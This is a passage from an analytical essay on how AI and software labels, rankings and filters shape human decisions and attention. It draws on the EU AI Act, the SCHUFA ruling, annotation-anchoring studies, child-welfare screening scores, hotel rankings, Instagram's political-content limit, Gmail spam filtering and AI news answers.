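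Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it, but this requirement does not apply to exempt filing tools. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice considered a similar question in case C-634/21 under another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The Court had to determine who makes the decision when a computer produces a score and someone else acts on it.

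SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret as business information. It also took the clerical view of its work, in which it had a financial interest, saying that it only passed information to its partners, who made the actual decisions.

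The Court rejected it on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also said that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it hadn't calculated the score.

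The SCHUFA judgment depends on what recipients do with the output, which the draft guidelines mostly leave aside. Under the AI Act, a provider classifies a system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the same score could be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only information when another bank reads the whole application and often departs from the score. The third premise of the argument that sorting is part of the decision is that later readers will not look past the label. The reasoning in SCHUFA makes this a condition that a court can check case by case.

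Applying the ruling to labels would take a further step. If software marks job applicants "strong match" or "weak match" and a recruiter opens only the first group, the label has the same effect on someone in the second group as a poor credit score, and a court could well treat it as the decision. But the Court ruled on a credit score, and it had evidence of near-total reliance on that score. The case would be harder if the recruiter opened a third of the "weak match" applications and sometimes invited one of those applicants to an interview. The ruling also doesn't help the charities, because Article 22 protects individuals, and a ministry that writes a general rule is not making a decision about any one of the organisations that wrote in.

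### Three labels

The middle view is easiest to test within a single setting that the AI Act covers. Suppose an office that decides who receives housing support, an essential public benefit, uses an assistant to sort what claimants send in. The assistant's labels include "invoice", "campaign response" and "low priority".

The label "invoice" raises few problems because it names a type of document, and a caseworker who opens the item can see at once whether it is right. If the assistant only puts invoices in a folder, the provider has a good case for the exemption. The answer changes if the office connects the label to an automatic step. Suppose a second program rejects any claim without an "invoice", and a claimant proves her rent with a handwritten receipt, which the assistant files under "letters". The label still describes the document, but the two programs together have refused her support,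 and under the Commission's rule on linked components they count as one system.

"Low priority" is at the other end. It openly rates the item, and the Commission's draft excludes scores and rankings from the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. In this office, the provider would therefore have to treat the assistant as high-risk or find another ground for exemption, which seems unlikely. The harm could still be small if caseworkers clear the whole queue every Friday, because a low-priority claim would wait only a few days longer and then get the same attention as the rest. But if they never reach the end of the queue, a claim with the same label is in effect refused without anyone signing the decision.

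The tag "campaign response" is harder to classify. An advice centre gives claimants a template letter for explaining why they need support, and the assistant tags the resulting letters because of their shared wording. The provider could argue that the tag describes where the text came from, or that it is a kind of duplicate detection, which recital 53 names as low-risk. But the visa example covers only exact duplicates, and these letters differ in the one paragraph that matters, where each claimant describes her own circumstances. The tag is a harmless note about style in an office where caseworkers read everything, but if they assume that template letters contain nothing new, it in effect rates the letter as "less useful".

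The middle view gives sensible answers at the two ends but an unreliable one in between. Checking the wording of labels is a reasonable first screen because anyone can do it before a system goes on sale, while reliance shows only once people are using it. A regulator could still refuse to exempt the "campaign response" tag, since the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and a tag that makes caseworkers skip letters may well influence outcomes. But the regulator would first have to learn that caseworkers skip them, and nothing in the exemption requires the provider or the benefits office to count how many of the tagged letters anyone opens.

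## Whether people follow a label when they can see the item

When a caseworker opens a letter, she has the claimant's own words beside the tag, and those who regard sorting as clerical work would expect the words to win. If they are right, people who judge the same material with and without a suggested label should reach much the same verdicts. (Items that nobody opens need other methods.)

### Working from a model's list of topics

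Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, gave four policy experts the transcripts of long interviews with influential people in Indian AI policy. The experts first had to agree on a category scheme. Two worked from the transcripts alone, while the other two also received a list of 22 topics that OpenAI's GPT-4 had drawn from them.

The two experts without the model's list found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into 27. The two with the list found 14 and 12, which they combined into only 12. They mostly merged or cut the model's topics and seldom added their own. All four experts then debated the topics and agreed on a final list of 20.

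Five of those 20 topics had no counterpart in the model's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of the five were minor in the transcripts, but civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the first set of documents and 5.1% of a later set. Policing and surveillance covered only 6%, but the research assistants taking notes on the discussion recorded that the experts adamantly defended it.

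A missing category is harder to spot than a wrong label. Someone who checks a paragraph on advocacy against the model's 22 topics will probably find a broader topic that roughly fits, and the resulting label will look defensible. In this study, two experts had worked without the list and could supply the topics it lacked. Nobody knows whether the two who had the list would eventually have added those five topics. With two people in each group, temperament could also explain much of the difference. One expert in each group found 14 topics.

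### Experts who moved towards the model

In the second stage, each expert labelled two new transcripts, paragraph by paragraph, with the 20 agreed topics. They labelled one transcript alone and the other with GPT-4's suggested labels, which they could keep or change. The experts averaged 96 words a minute alone and 225 with suggestions, a gain of about 134%. These averages exclude one expert who had to stop repeatedly, and whose recorded speed was higher alone (250 words a minute) than with suggestions (208). Including that expert cuts the gain to about 64%.

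Choi and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against the experts' labels. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the model assigned. GPT-4 had a precision of 44.0% and a recall of 57.7% when scored against the experts who had worked alone, compared with 71.4% and 79.5% when scored against those who had seen its suggestions.

An expert working alone agreed with 44 of every hundred labels that GPT-4 assigned, while an expert who had seen the labels agreed with 71. Both calculations used the same labels for the same four transcripts, so the increase came entirely from a change in the experts' answers. A company that measures its tagging software by asking staff to check the tags will get the higher figure.

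Some of the gap could still come from differences between the experts, since a different one handled each version of a transcript. It is better to compare each expert's labels with and without suggestions. All four agreed more with the model on the transcript where they saw its labels, but the increase ranged from about 3 to 55 points on a scale that corrects for chance agreement.

That range also shows that four people are too few to prove much. The study reports odds of about one in a hundred trillion that a difference this large would arise by chance, but the calculation treats each of the 176 paragraphs per condition as separate evidence. One expert's labels all reflect that expert's habits, so they are not independent. Adding more paragraphs would tell us more about these four experts but almost nothing about a fifth, who might resemble the one whose labels barely changed.

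### The same test with hundreds of people

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger test and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, using a scheme of 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Across all the experiments, they report 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations in the full text, but 350 and 7,000 in the abstract published in the conference proceedings.

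The first group saw no suggestions. The second saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text that began "Suggested tags". The third saw the same line with the words "from AI" added. In the fourth, the form highlighted the suggested answers. The main measure was the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown (range over three formats) |
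|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference. At the usual threshold of three annotators, uptake in the format with that disclosure differed from uptake in the other formats by at most six percentage points. Annotators also found the suggestions about equally helpful in every format. Highlighting had the clearest effect, since it produced the 38% figure for unanimous agreement.

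Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. People who saw suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about the quality of the suggestions. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as everyone else and felt more confident in their answers. In the two text formats, they still had to select each label themselves, so adopting a suggestion took more effort than ignoring it.

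The suggestions changed what a reader would learn from the excerpts. Four excerpts received the label "Basing decisions on data" from a majority of people working unaided, but 19 received it from a majority of those who saw the text suggestions. Without the suggestions, it was by far the rarest of three personal motives for a decision about vaccination. With them, it tied with the wish to get back to normal. A health department that relied on the second count might decide to publish more statistics, even though both counts came from the same residents' comments.

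As in the smaller study, the models' scores rose when annotators had seen the models' labels, although the models had not changed. GPT-4's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its labels. For the label "Health Education & Support", the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators could see its suggestions. The two models also agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with unaided people. A second model might therefore approve the first one's labels because both apply the categories in the same way.

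The crowdworkers had no stake in these conversations and no special knowledge of them. Schroeder and colleagues think experts might resist suggestions more. The results from the four policy experts are some evidence against this, but the sample is small.

### When following the label is the right thing to do

Neither study shows that the suggestions made anyone's answers worse. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that anchoring, in its original sense, occurs even when the first figure is arbitrary, such as a random number. But a label from a capable model carries information, so a sensible reader should give it some weight. Calling the effect "anchoring" tends to obscure this by making every change of mind sound like a mistake.

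People who label alone also overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labels sentences in several languages by what they reveal about the speaker. Human annotators who worked through large batches were usually right when they applied a label, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often about 0.5. In one case, the model flagged an Italian sentence, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which human annotators had not done. The recall figures come from a subset that concentrates on disagreements between people and the model, so people probably miss less in ordinary work.

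Researchers need an answer key that the model hasn't influenced to tell whether its output corrected people or misled them, and the choice of key can change the result a good deal. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged 50 medical images before and after seeing an AI system's output. Judged by the images' original labels, the output turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. The researchers then applied a separate standard from radiologists to the 27 images that were unambiguous under it. The output helped in 61 of these cases and did harm in 40, a net gain of 1.5 points.

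The participants in that study mostly kept to their own view. Judged against the original labels, seeing the AI's output changed whether their answer was correct in 243 of 2,550 cases, or fewer than one in ten. They had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the crowdworkers saw the suggestion from the start. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but this order may well be part of the reason the participants kept to their own view. Auditors can also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

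### Reviewers of AI-generated advertisements

GPT-4 and the version of Llama in that experiment are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The two studies are more useful as evidence about the people who read the labels. A November 2026 study found that labels from much newer models had a similar influence on staff who review video advertisements.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that generates 15-second product ads from catalogue pages. Generated video often gets details wrong, such as by adding an extra pocket to a pair of trousers. AI systems that the company calls judges flag these faults. A human reviewer then accepts or rejects each finding with one click while looking at the catalogue photos. Accepting a finding copies it into the reviewer's own answer.

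Five reviewers went through 120 ads in this way. On 60 of them, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers later judged the same 60 ads with the findings hidden and marked 26% on average. One of the two had also taken part in the original review. That person marked 57% of scenes with the findings on screen and 19% without them two weeks later, even though remembering the findings should have brought the two figures closer together.

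Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products. On 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, the judge's precision was only 0.46. Defective scenes may have been more common in the reviewed ads, which would make the judge's flags right more often, so the gap does not establish that reviewers approved many false alarms.

The blind labels allow a rough estimate of how many of the judge's flags were right. On the scenes with blind labels, the judge flagged 26 of 29 defective ones (90%) and 30 of 91 clean ones (33%). In the main review it flagged 70% of all scenes. If its error rates were the same there, the share of scenes with a defect, *x*, satisfies 0.90*x* + 0.33(1 − *x*) = 0.70, so *x* is about 65%. In that case about 84% of its flags were right, and reviewers who accepted 75% were slightly too sceptical.

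But the judge may have raised more false alarms in the main review. The blind set leaves out 26 scenes that the labellers disagreed on, probably the hard ones, and the reviewers who worked without findings marked far fewer than 65% of scenes. Nobody labelled the main set blind, so Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't determine "how much acceptance is over-trust". They can show that the findings more than doubled the number of scenes people marked.

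The findings may have had part of this effect by keeping reviewers alert. One person saw the ads both with and without the findings. Without them, that person marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20. With them, the rate was about 60% in both sets. A steady list of flags also directs attention to the problems on it. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 90% of the product problems that the judge had not flagged were noticed by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of those it had flagged.

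### A true label in the emergency department

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency department visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. Before the doctor sees a patient, a nurse enters a short reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits the entry mentioned heart failure, and in the rest it gave only something like "shortness of breath".

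Doctors tested 8.8% of patients for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure, and 13.4% when it didn't. When the note mentioned heart failure, they also started clot tests about 15 minutes later and ordered more blood tests for heart failure. These figures adjust for recorded differences in the patients' health and compare visits to the same doctor.

Emergency doctors diagnosed a clot in 0.08% of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure, compared with 0.23% of the others. Within 30 days, however, the rates were nearly the same, at 1.2% and 1.1%. Ly and colleagues infer that the first group had clots just as often but that doctors found them later. About 4,400 visits had a note mentioning heart failure, so the differences amount to only about 200 fewer tests and about seven fewer diagnoses in the emergency department over eight years.

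The nurses' notes were accurate, because all these patients had heart failure. Even an accurate label can therefore influence a decision, by making one explanation prominent while another remains possible. Checking only whether an assistant's labels are correct would miss this influence.

The study is observational, so the notes may not have caused the difference. A nurse may have mentioned heart failure because of signs that never reached the database. Patients who blamed their heart may also have told the doctor so directly, in which case the doctor was responding to the patient rather than to the note. The researchers also don't know whether the delays led to other harm. They suggest giving doctors the symptoms first, without a diagnosis, which would leave the doctors to choose the category.

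### Screeners who overrode the score

The best evidence that people can disregard a label comes from a software fault. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The system also marked some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

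For some time the software fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some families' scores were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done.

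Workers investigated 66% of all the cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those marked only because of the fault. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underrated families that social workers visited had a case opened for services, compared with 15% of the other visited families in that range, so the call workers had evidently noticed real differences between the families.

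The screeners took the tool into account. After they started using it, they investigated 71% of the cases that the corrected calculation puts in the mandatory group, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. They corrected the tool's errors unevenly, and a score that was too high made them noticeably more sceptical only at the top of the scale. A family wrongly marked as mandatory was still more likely than not to be investigated, though some would have been investigated anyway, because many of the errors were small.

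Scores that are too low matter most for triage because they can cause an urgent case to be handled last. The workers dealt well with these errors. They investigated about the same share of the families who should have had the mandatory mark whatever score the screen displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

### When readers resist

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked county staff what might explain this. Workers heard the call itself and had time to open the family's records, which still showed the correct history when the software had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and workers who start later may not do as well.

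Access to independent information seems to matter most. The call and the records let a screener see that a low score didn't fit the family. The crowdworkers had only the short excerpt the model had read, and an excerpt that supports several readings won't contradict a plausible suggestion. The ad reviewers accepted most findings about products but rejected 153 of the 187 claims that the narrator had mispronounced a word. People can usually hear whether a familiar word sounds right, but checking the exact shape of a suitcase wheel takes more work.

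The emergency doctors could also have obtained independent information by ordering a test for a clot, but the note seems to have affected whether they ordered it. Independent information protects readers only if they get it without first having to suspect the label.

Time helps a screener who has records to open, but time alone doesn't keep people from following labels. The crowdworkers spent longer on each excerpt when they had suggestions, and still adopted most of them. Labels can also influence someone who already knows the material. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a researcher read all the survey responses and sorted 400 of them by hand before any model did. She then looked at a model's labels before making her own full pass, and noticed that they had made her more sensitive to one category, "Obedient".

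The effort of disagreeing with a label explains less than one might expect. Disagreeing took the screeners the most effort, since they had to talk to a supervisor, but they still dropped a third of the mandatory cases. The ad reviewers could reject a finding as easily as accept it, and they accepted most of the findings about products. Effort probably has some effect. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people corrected labels from an AI system, found a weak tendency to report fewer errors when that saved work. Participants who disliked AI changed more labels, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. More than half of the participants skipped the survey on attitudes, so this result may not hold for them.

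None of these studies varied time, independent information and cost separately, and they also differ in their people, tasks and label quality. The ranking is therefore an interpretation of the cases, and a controlled experiment could change it.

Whether people follow a label could also change with longer exposure. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to an algorithm as they use it. They split the full effect of assistance into an immediate effect, on someone who gets help for the first time, and a habituation effect, the further change after help with every earlier decision. Suppose labels make a caseworker's decisions 6 points more accurate on the first day, but she gradually stops checking them and loses 8 points. The full effect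 is 6 − 8 = −2, although a one-day trial would show a gain of 6. Habituation can also make her more accurate, if she learns which labels to distrust.

The crowdworkers' task took about 35 minutes on average, whereas Siegler used his email agents for months before he stopped checking the inbox. More accurate models could make checking seem pointless for longer, because each check would be less likely to find anything.

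An official at the ministry may take the tag "campaign" to mean that a private individual wrote the letter. If a charity wrote it, the letterhead is enough to correct her. She may also take the tag to mean that the letter contains nothing new. To discover that mistake, she has to compare the letter's paragraphs with the template, and the tag gives her a reason to skip the comparison.

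## What labels do to items nobody opens, from feeds to inboxes

In the experiments on labels and judgement, the researchers made sure that the crowdworkers had every excerpt on screen and that the child-welfare screeners heard every call. People may never open some of the items in an inbox or a feed, so those experiments show only part of what a label can do.

Suppose the ministry's official notices 70% of the wrong tags on the letters she opens. If she opened every letter in the campaign pile, she would correct 70 of every hundred wrong tags. But she opens only 5% of the letters, so on average she corrects 100 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5. With flawless judgement she would still correct only five. Anchoring experiments measure the 70% detection rate, and a warning to distrust labels can raise only that rate. Research on hotel lists, social media feeds and spam folders deals with the 5% opening rate.

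### What a high place is worth

The position effect is the extra attention an item gets because of its place, regardless of its content. It is hard to measure because most sites put their best items first. Suppose travellers click on a good hotel 20% of the time in first place and 10% in second, and on a poor hotel 10% of the time in first place and 5% in second. A site that always lists the good hotel first will record click rates of 20% and 5%, as if first place quadrupled the clicks. If the site randomizes the order, first place averages 15% and second place 7.5%. This shows that first place only doubles the clicks, and the rest of the original gap was due to the hotels' quality.

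The travel site Expedia ran an experiment in which some users saw its normal hotel ranking and others saw the same sort of list in random order. Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, made from late 2012 to mid-2013, in the doctoral dissertation *The Power of Rankings*. The order was random in 31% of them. In the random lists, people clicked on hotels in the first five places 6.2 percentage points more often than on those in 21st place or below, after adjusting for price, stars and other features. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. The 6.2-point difference is large, since people clicked on only about 4% of the hotels they were shown.

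When Expedia listed hotels in random order, people who clicked on a hotel were about equally likely to book it wherever it appeared. Under Expedia's normal ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, presumably because they suited the traveller better. The journal version of the study, *The Power of Rankings* (2018), estimates that people behave, on average, as though looking one place further down the list costs them $1.92. An earlier estimate, made without random ordering, was as high as $35.

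People might click near the top to save effort, or because they assume that a site lists its best offers first. Ursu separated the two explanations using advertisements for unnamed hotels, which Expedia usually put in places 5, 11, 17 and 23. Each advertisement pushed the next hotel down one place without changing its rank among the hotels. People still clicked on that hotel less often, which suggests that they click near the top to save effort.

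These results support half of the third premise in the argument that sorting is part of the decision, namely that readers don't open what the sorting set aside. They also suggest that once someone has opened an item, its placement alone influences them less than a visible tag does. Rank had no measurable influence on people who had opened a hotel's page, whereas the experts and crowdworkers followed suggested labels even with the text in front of them. If a colleague persuades the official to open a letter from the bottom of an untagged pile, the letter may well get a fair reading.

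The data include only searches with at least one click, so anyone who gave up on a random list without clicking is missing. The random lists also led to only 3,930 bookings. All the hotels were on one page, so a user could see every one by scrolling.

### A label that keeps posts out of recommendations

An item labeled ineligible for a list loses every reader the list would have brought it, while an item ranked low loses only some. On 9 February 2024, Instagram's owner, Meta, announced that Instagram would "no longer recommend content about politics" where it suggests posts and accounts that people don't already follow. The limit was on by default for everyone, though users could turn it off in the settings, and followers could still see an account's political posts.

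Meta said it wanted Instagram to be "a great experience for everyone", and it had argued for some years that many users wanted less politics in their feeds. It didn't explain exactly how it identified political posts. A screenshot in its announcement mentioned governments, elections and "social topics that affect a group of people and/or society at large". Read literally, that could include a post about a hospital closing. A user who had never heard of the setting had little chance of noticing its effect, because other posts always filled the space.

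Accountable Tech's *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024) tried to measure that effect. The campaign group collected weekly statistics from five large accounts: Hillary Clinton, Feminist, the Human Rights Campaign, GLAAD and Field Team 6. It fitted a trend line to the average reach of each account's posts between 8 March and 24 May 2024. Each week, reach fell by an average of 6.5% of the first week's level, which adds up to 65% over ten weeks.

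This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Accountable Tech was campaigning against the policy and picked the accounts, which all have broadly progressive audiences. The study had no control group, such as cooking or football accounts of a similar size, so the decline could reflect a general change at Instagram or a spring with less news. Meta reportedly began applying the limit in the week of 18 March, which leaves about ten days of earlier data. The first week also serves as the baseline, so one very popular post that week would make the later decline look steeper. A weekly fall of 6.5% of the starting level would reach zero in the sixteenth week, so the trend can't have continued for long.

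If the limit affected only recommendations, and followers still saw the posts as before, a 65% drop in reach would mean that at least 65% of these accounts' reach had come from people to whom Instagram recommended the posts. That is possible for posts that spread widely, but the report doesn't separate followers from others. Some decline is very likely, since Meta had said it would stop recommending such posts.

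On 26 June 2024, the day before a presidential debate, the setting reverted to limiting political content, even for people who had chosen otherwise, and did so again each time they reopened the app. A Meta spokesman called this an error. In January 2025 Meta dropped the default limit and announced that it would recommend political posts again, with a setting for seeing more or fewer of them.

### Campaign emails in the spam folder

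Spam filters send messages to a folder that people rarely open. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested how these filters treated campaign emails before the 2020 US elections. The researchers, from North Carolina State University, opened 34 accounts each with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them all up for emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. Between July and November, the accounts received 318,108 emails.

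In accounts that nobody touched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic emails to spam. Yahoo also sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

Gmail's gap is by far the widest in percentage points, and it got nearly all the publicity. But Outlook's filter was more lopsided in the ratio of emails that reached the inbox, which are the only ones a voter sees. If each party sends 100 emails, a Gmail inbox receives about 92 from Democrats and 32 from Republicans, or nearly three to one. An Outlook inbox receives about 4 from Democrats and 25 from Republicans, or about six to one in favor of Republicans.

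Iqbal and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because Republicans wrote emails that look more like spam. They paired emails from the two parties that were similar in features such as length, readability, capital letters and number of links, and separately paired them by subject matter. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

The researchers also trained some of the filters, as a user might. With each service, they opened every email daily in four accounts, repeatedly moved everything in the inbox to spam in four others, and moved everything in spam to the inbox in another four.

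| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Opening the emails made almost no difference in any of the services. Rescuing them from spam nearly closed the gap in Gmail but had little effect in Outlook or Yahoo, so the researchers could not recommend one habit to every user. Rescuing emails also requires looking in the spam folder, which most people don't do, so only Gmail users who already suspected the filter could correct it.

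Google told Axios, "Political affiliation has absolutely no bearing on mail classifications in Gmail" (*Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails*, 2022). It gave a longer answer after a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. According to the commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), Google objected that the study used very few Gmail addresses, 34 compared with 1.5 billion users, and put only four in each training group. It added that the two parties had not sent identical emails, and that the researchers had not considered whether senders were authenticated or how often other users had marked their emails as spam.

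The objection about numbers is the weaker one because Gmail treated the 22 untouched accounts much alike. Another thousand new accounts would probably have given a similar figure, though accounts with years of history might not. The objection about senders is much stronger because matching two emails by length and links doesn't control for the reputations of the campaigns that sent them. Iqbal and colleagues thought the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and saw no reason to think anyone had built in the bias on purpose. Krebs on Security (2025) gives a similar explanation for later complaints. Experts who track spam told the site that WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, had more messages blocked because its sending methods were much spammier than those of ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart.

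A filter can therefore ignore party and still treat the parties very differently. A Republican voter can miss emails she signed up for from her candidate because other people complained about them, or because the campaign hired a careless mailing firm. The effect on what she reads is the same as if Google had meant to treat the parties differently.

American authorities have mostly examined intent and legal standing. In January 2023 the Federal Election Commission found no reason to believe that Google had made an illegal contribution to Democrats. Under its test, a filter that serves a commercial purpose isn't a contribution, even if a candidate benefits. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, warned Google's parent company in a letter that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice and could lead to an investigation (Ferguson,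 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). The letter was based on press reports and complaints, and contained no new measurements.

The Republican National Committee sued Google, alleging that Gmail diverted its emails to spam for a short period every month from February to September 2022. In the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), three federal appeals judges upheld the dismissal of the case. They were deciding whether the allegations could support a legal claim, not whether the filter was biased. They pointed out that Google provides filtering as a service to Gmail's users, and that the committee wasn't one of them. They also thought that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering. On this reasoning, senders may have the least right to complain about a filtering error even though they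 usually have the best evidence of it.

Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, reports that Google has since given political senders another route to the inbox. From 8 September, qualifying candidates, parties and committees can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they verify who they are, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. This uses a label to guarantee a category of sender a place in the inbox, rather than to keep mail out. A local charity that met the same standards would still have to pass the filter.

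Nobody has firmly established what the filtering costs. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, describes a study in which two American academics, Ellis and Powell, estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million, during two periods in 2025 when email services were sending WinRed's messages to spam. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first online gift unless it includes what the donors would have given later. One period ended when Google stopped using an outside blacklist that had wrongly flagged the messages. First-time donations reportedly fell by 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during that period, so a donor with accounts at two of these companies might have missed the message in both.

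Email sorting also goes beyond the spam folder. The Markup (2020), a news organisation, signed up a new Gmail address for emails from political groups and received 5,134 in four months. About 40% went to spam and 50% to Promotions. "Promotions" is a much milder label than "spam", but it kept more of the emails out of the main inbox.

### When an AI layer widens attention

Placement can also lead people to things they would have missed. Critics of personalised feeds have long worried about "filter bubbles", in which software narrows what each person sees until people have little in common. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI answers have that effect on readers of The Washington Post.

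The newspaper ran the experiment on its own website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. It randomly assigned 37,561 readers to two groups when they first searched the site. Of these, 26,639 got the usual list of articles. The other 10,922 got the same kind of list from the same archive, with an AI-written answer above it that cited up to five articles.

The researchers sorted the articles into 58 topics and called the 14 with the most readers "shared". They measured breadth by the effective number of topics, which depends on how evenly someone's reading is spread. A reader who divides her attention equally among four topics scores 4, while one who gives 70% to one topic and 10% to each of three others scores about 2.6. If *p* is the share of reading on each topic, the score is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

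| Measure | Usual results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Readers reached by a shared topic, counting answers and articles | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers reached by a shared topic, counting opened articles only | 36.9% | 35.1% |

On the main measures, readers with AI answers covered more topics and gave less of their attention to the most popular ones, yet had more in common with each other. They took in 69% more information on shared topics, searched 29% more often and spent 13% more time on the site.

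The last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on the AI answers themselves. Lee and colleagues count an answer as consumed as soon as it appears on the screen, whether or not anyone reads it, and they take its topics from the articles it cites. Adding an answer to every search will therefore almost inevitably raise the total. When only opened articles are counted, shared topics reached slightly fewer readers, and the typical reader's choice of articles was not clearly broader. Some of the widening still remains, as readers with AI answers opened 6% more articles and their choices shifted towards less popular topics.

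The two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for those differences hardly changed the results. A larger limitation is that the newspaper added the AI answer without removing anything, so a reader who distrusted the answer could scroll down to the usual list. Even so, the share of searches that led to a click on that list fell by 21 percentage points, and clicks on the cited articles rose by 14 points. Much of the position effect now depended on which five articles the software cited. An assistant that shows five emails and leaves the other ninety in place might widen attention in the same way, by bringing up a message that its owner would have skipped, but if it replaces the inbox, the owner can't scroll down to the rest.

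### From feeds to a personal assistant

The effort of looking further probably deters people using assistants, as it does people using feeds. Opening a second tab, or asking an agent for the emails it left out, takes at least as much effort as scrolling past another hotel. But the figure of $1.92 per place in a list of hotels can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in an assistant.

Companies that make assistants also have less reason to favour whatever holds attention than social media companies, which earn money from the time people spend on their services. Someone who pays for an email agent wants to spend less time on email, which removes one source of distortion. But Google says Gmail's spam filter was also meant only to deliver the emails people wanted, and it still produced a gap of 59 percentage points between the parties.

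Emails have fewer substitutes than items in a feed or a ranked list. A traveller who never sees the hotel in 25th place will usually find another that is nearly as good, and someone who misses one post about an election will come across others. But no other email can replace the accountant's question or the school's notice about an allergy.

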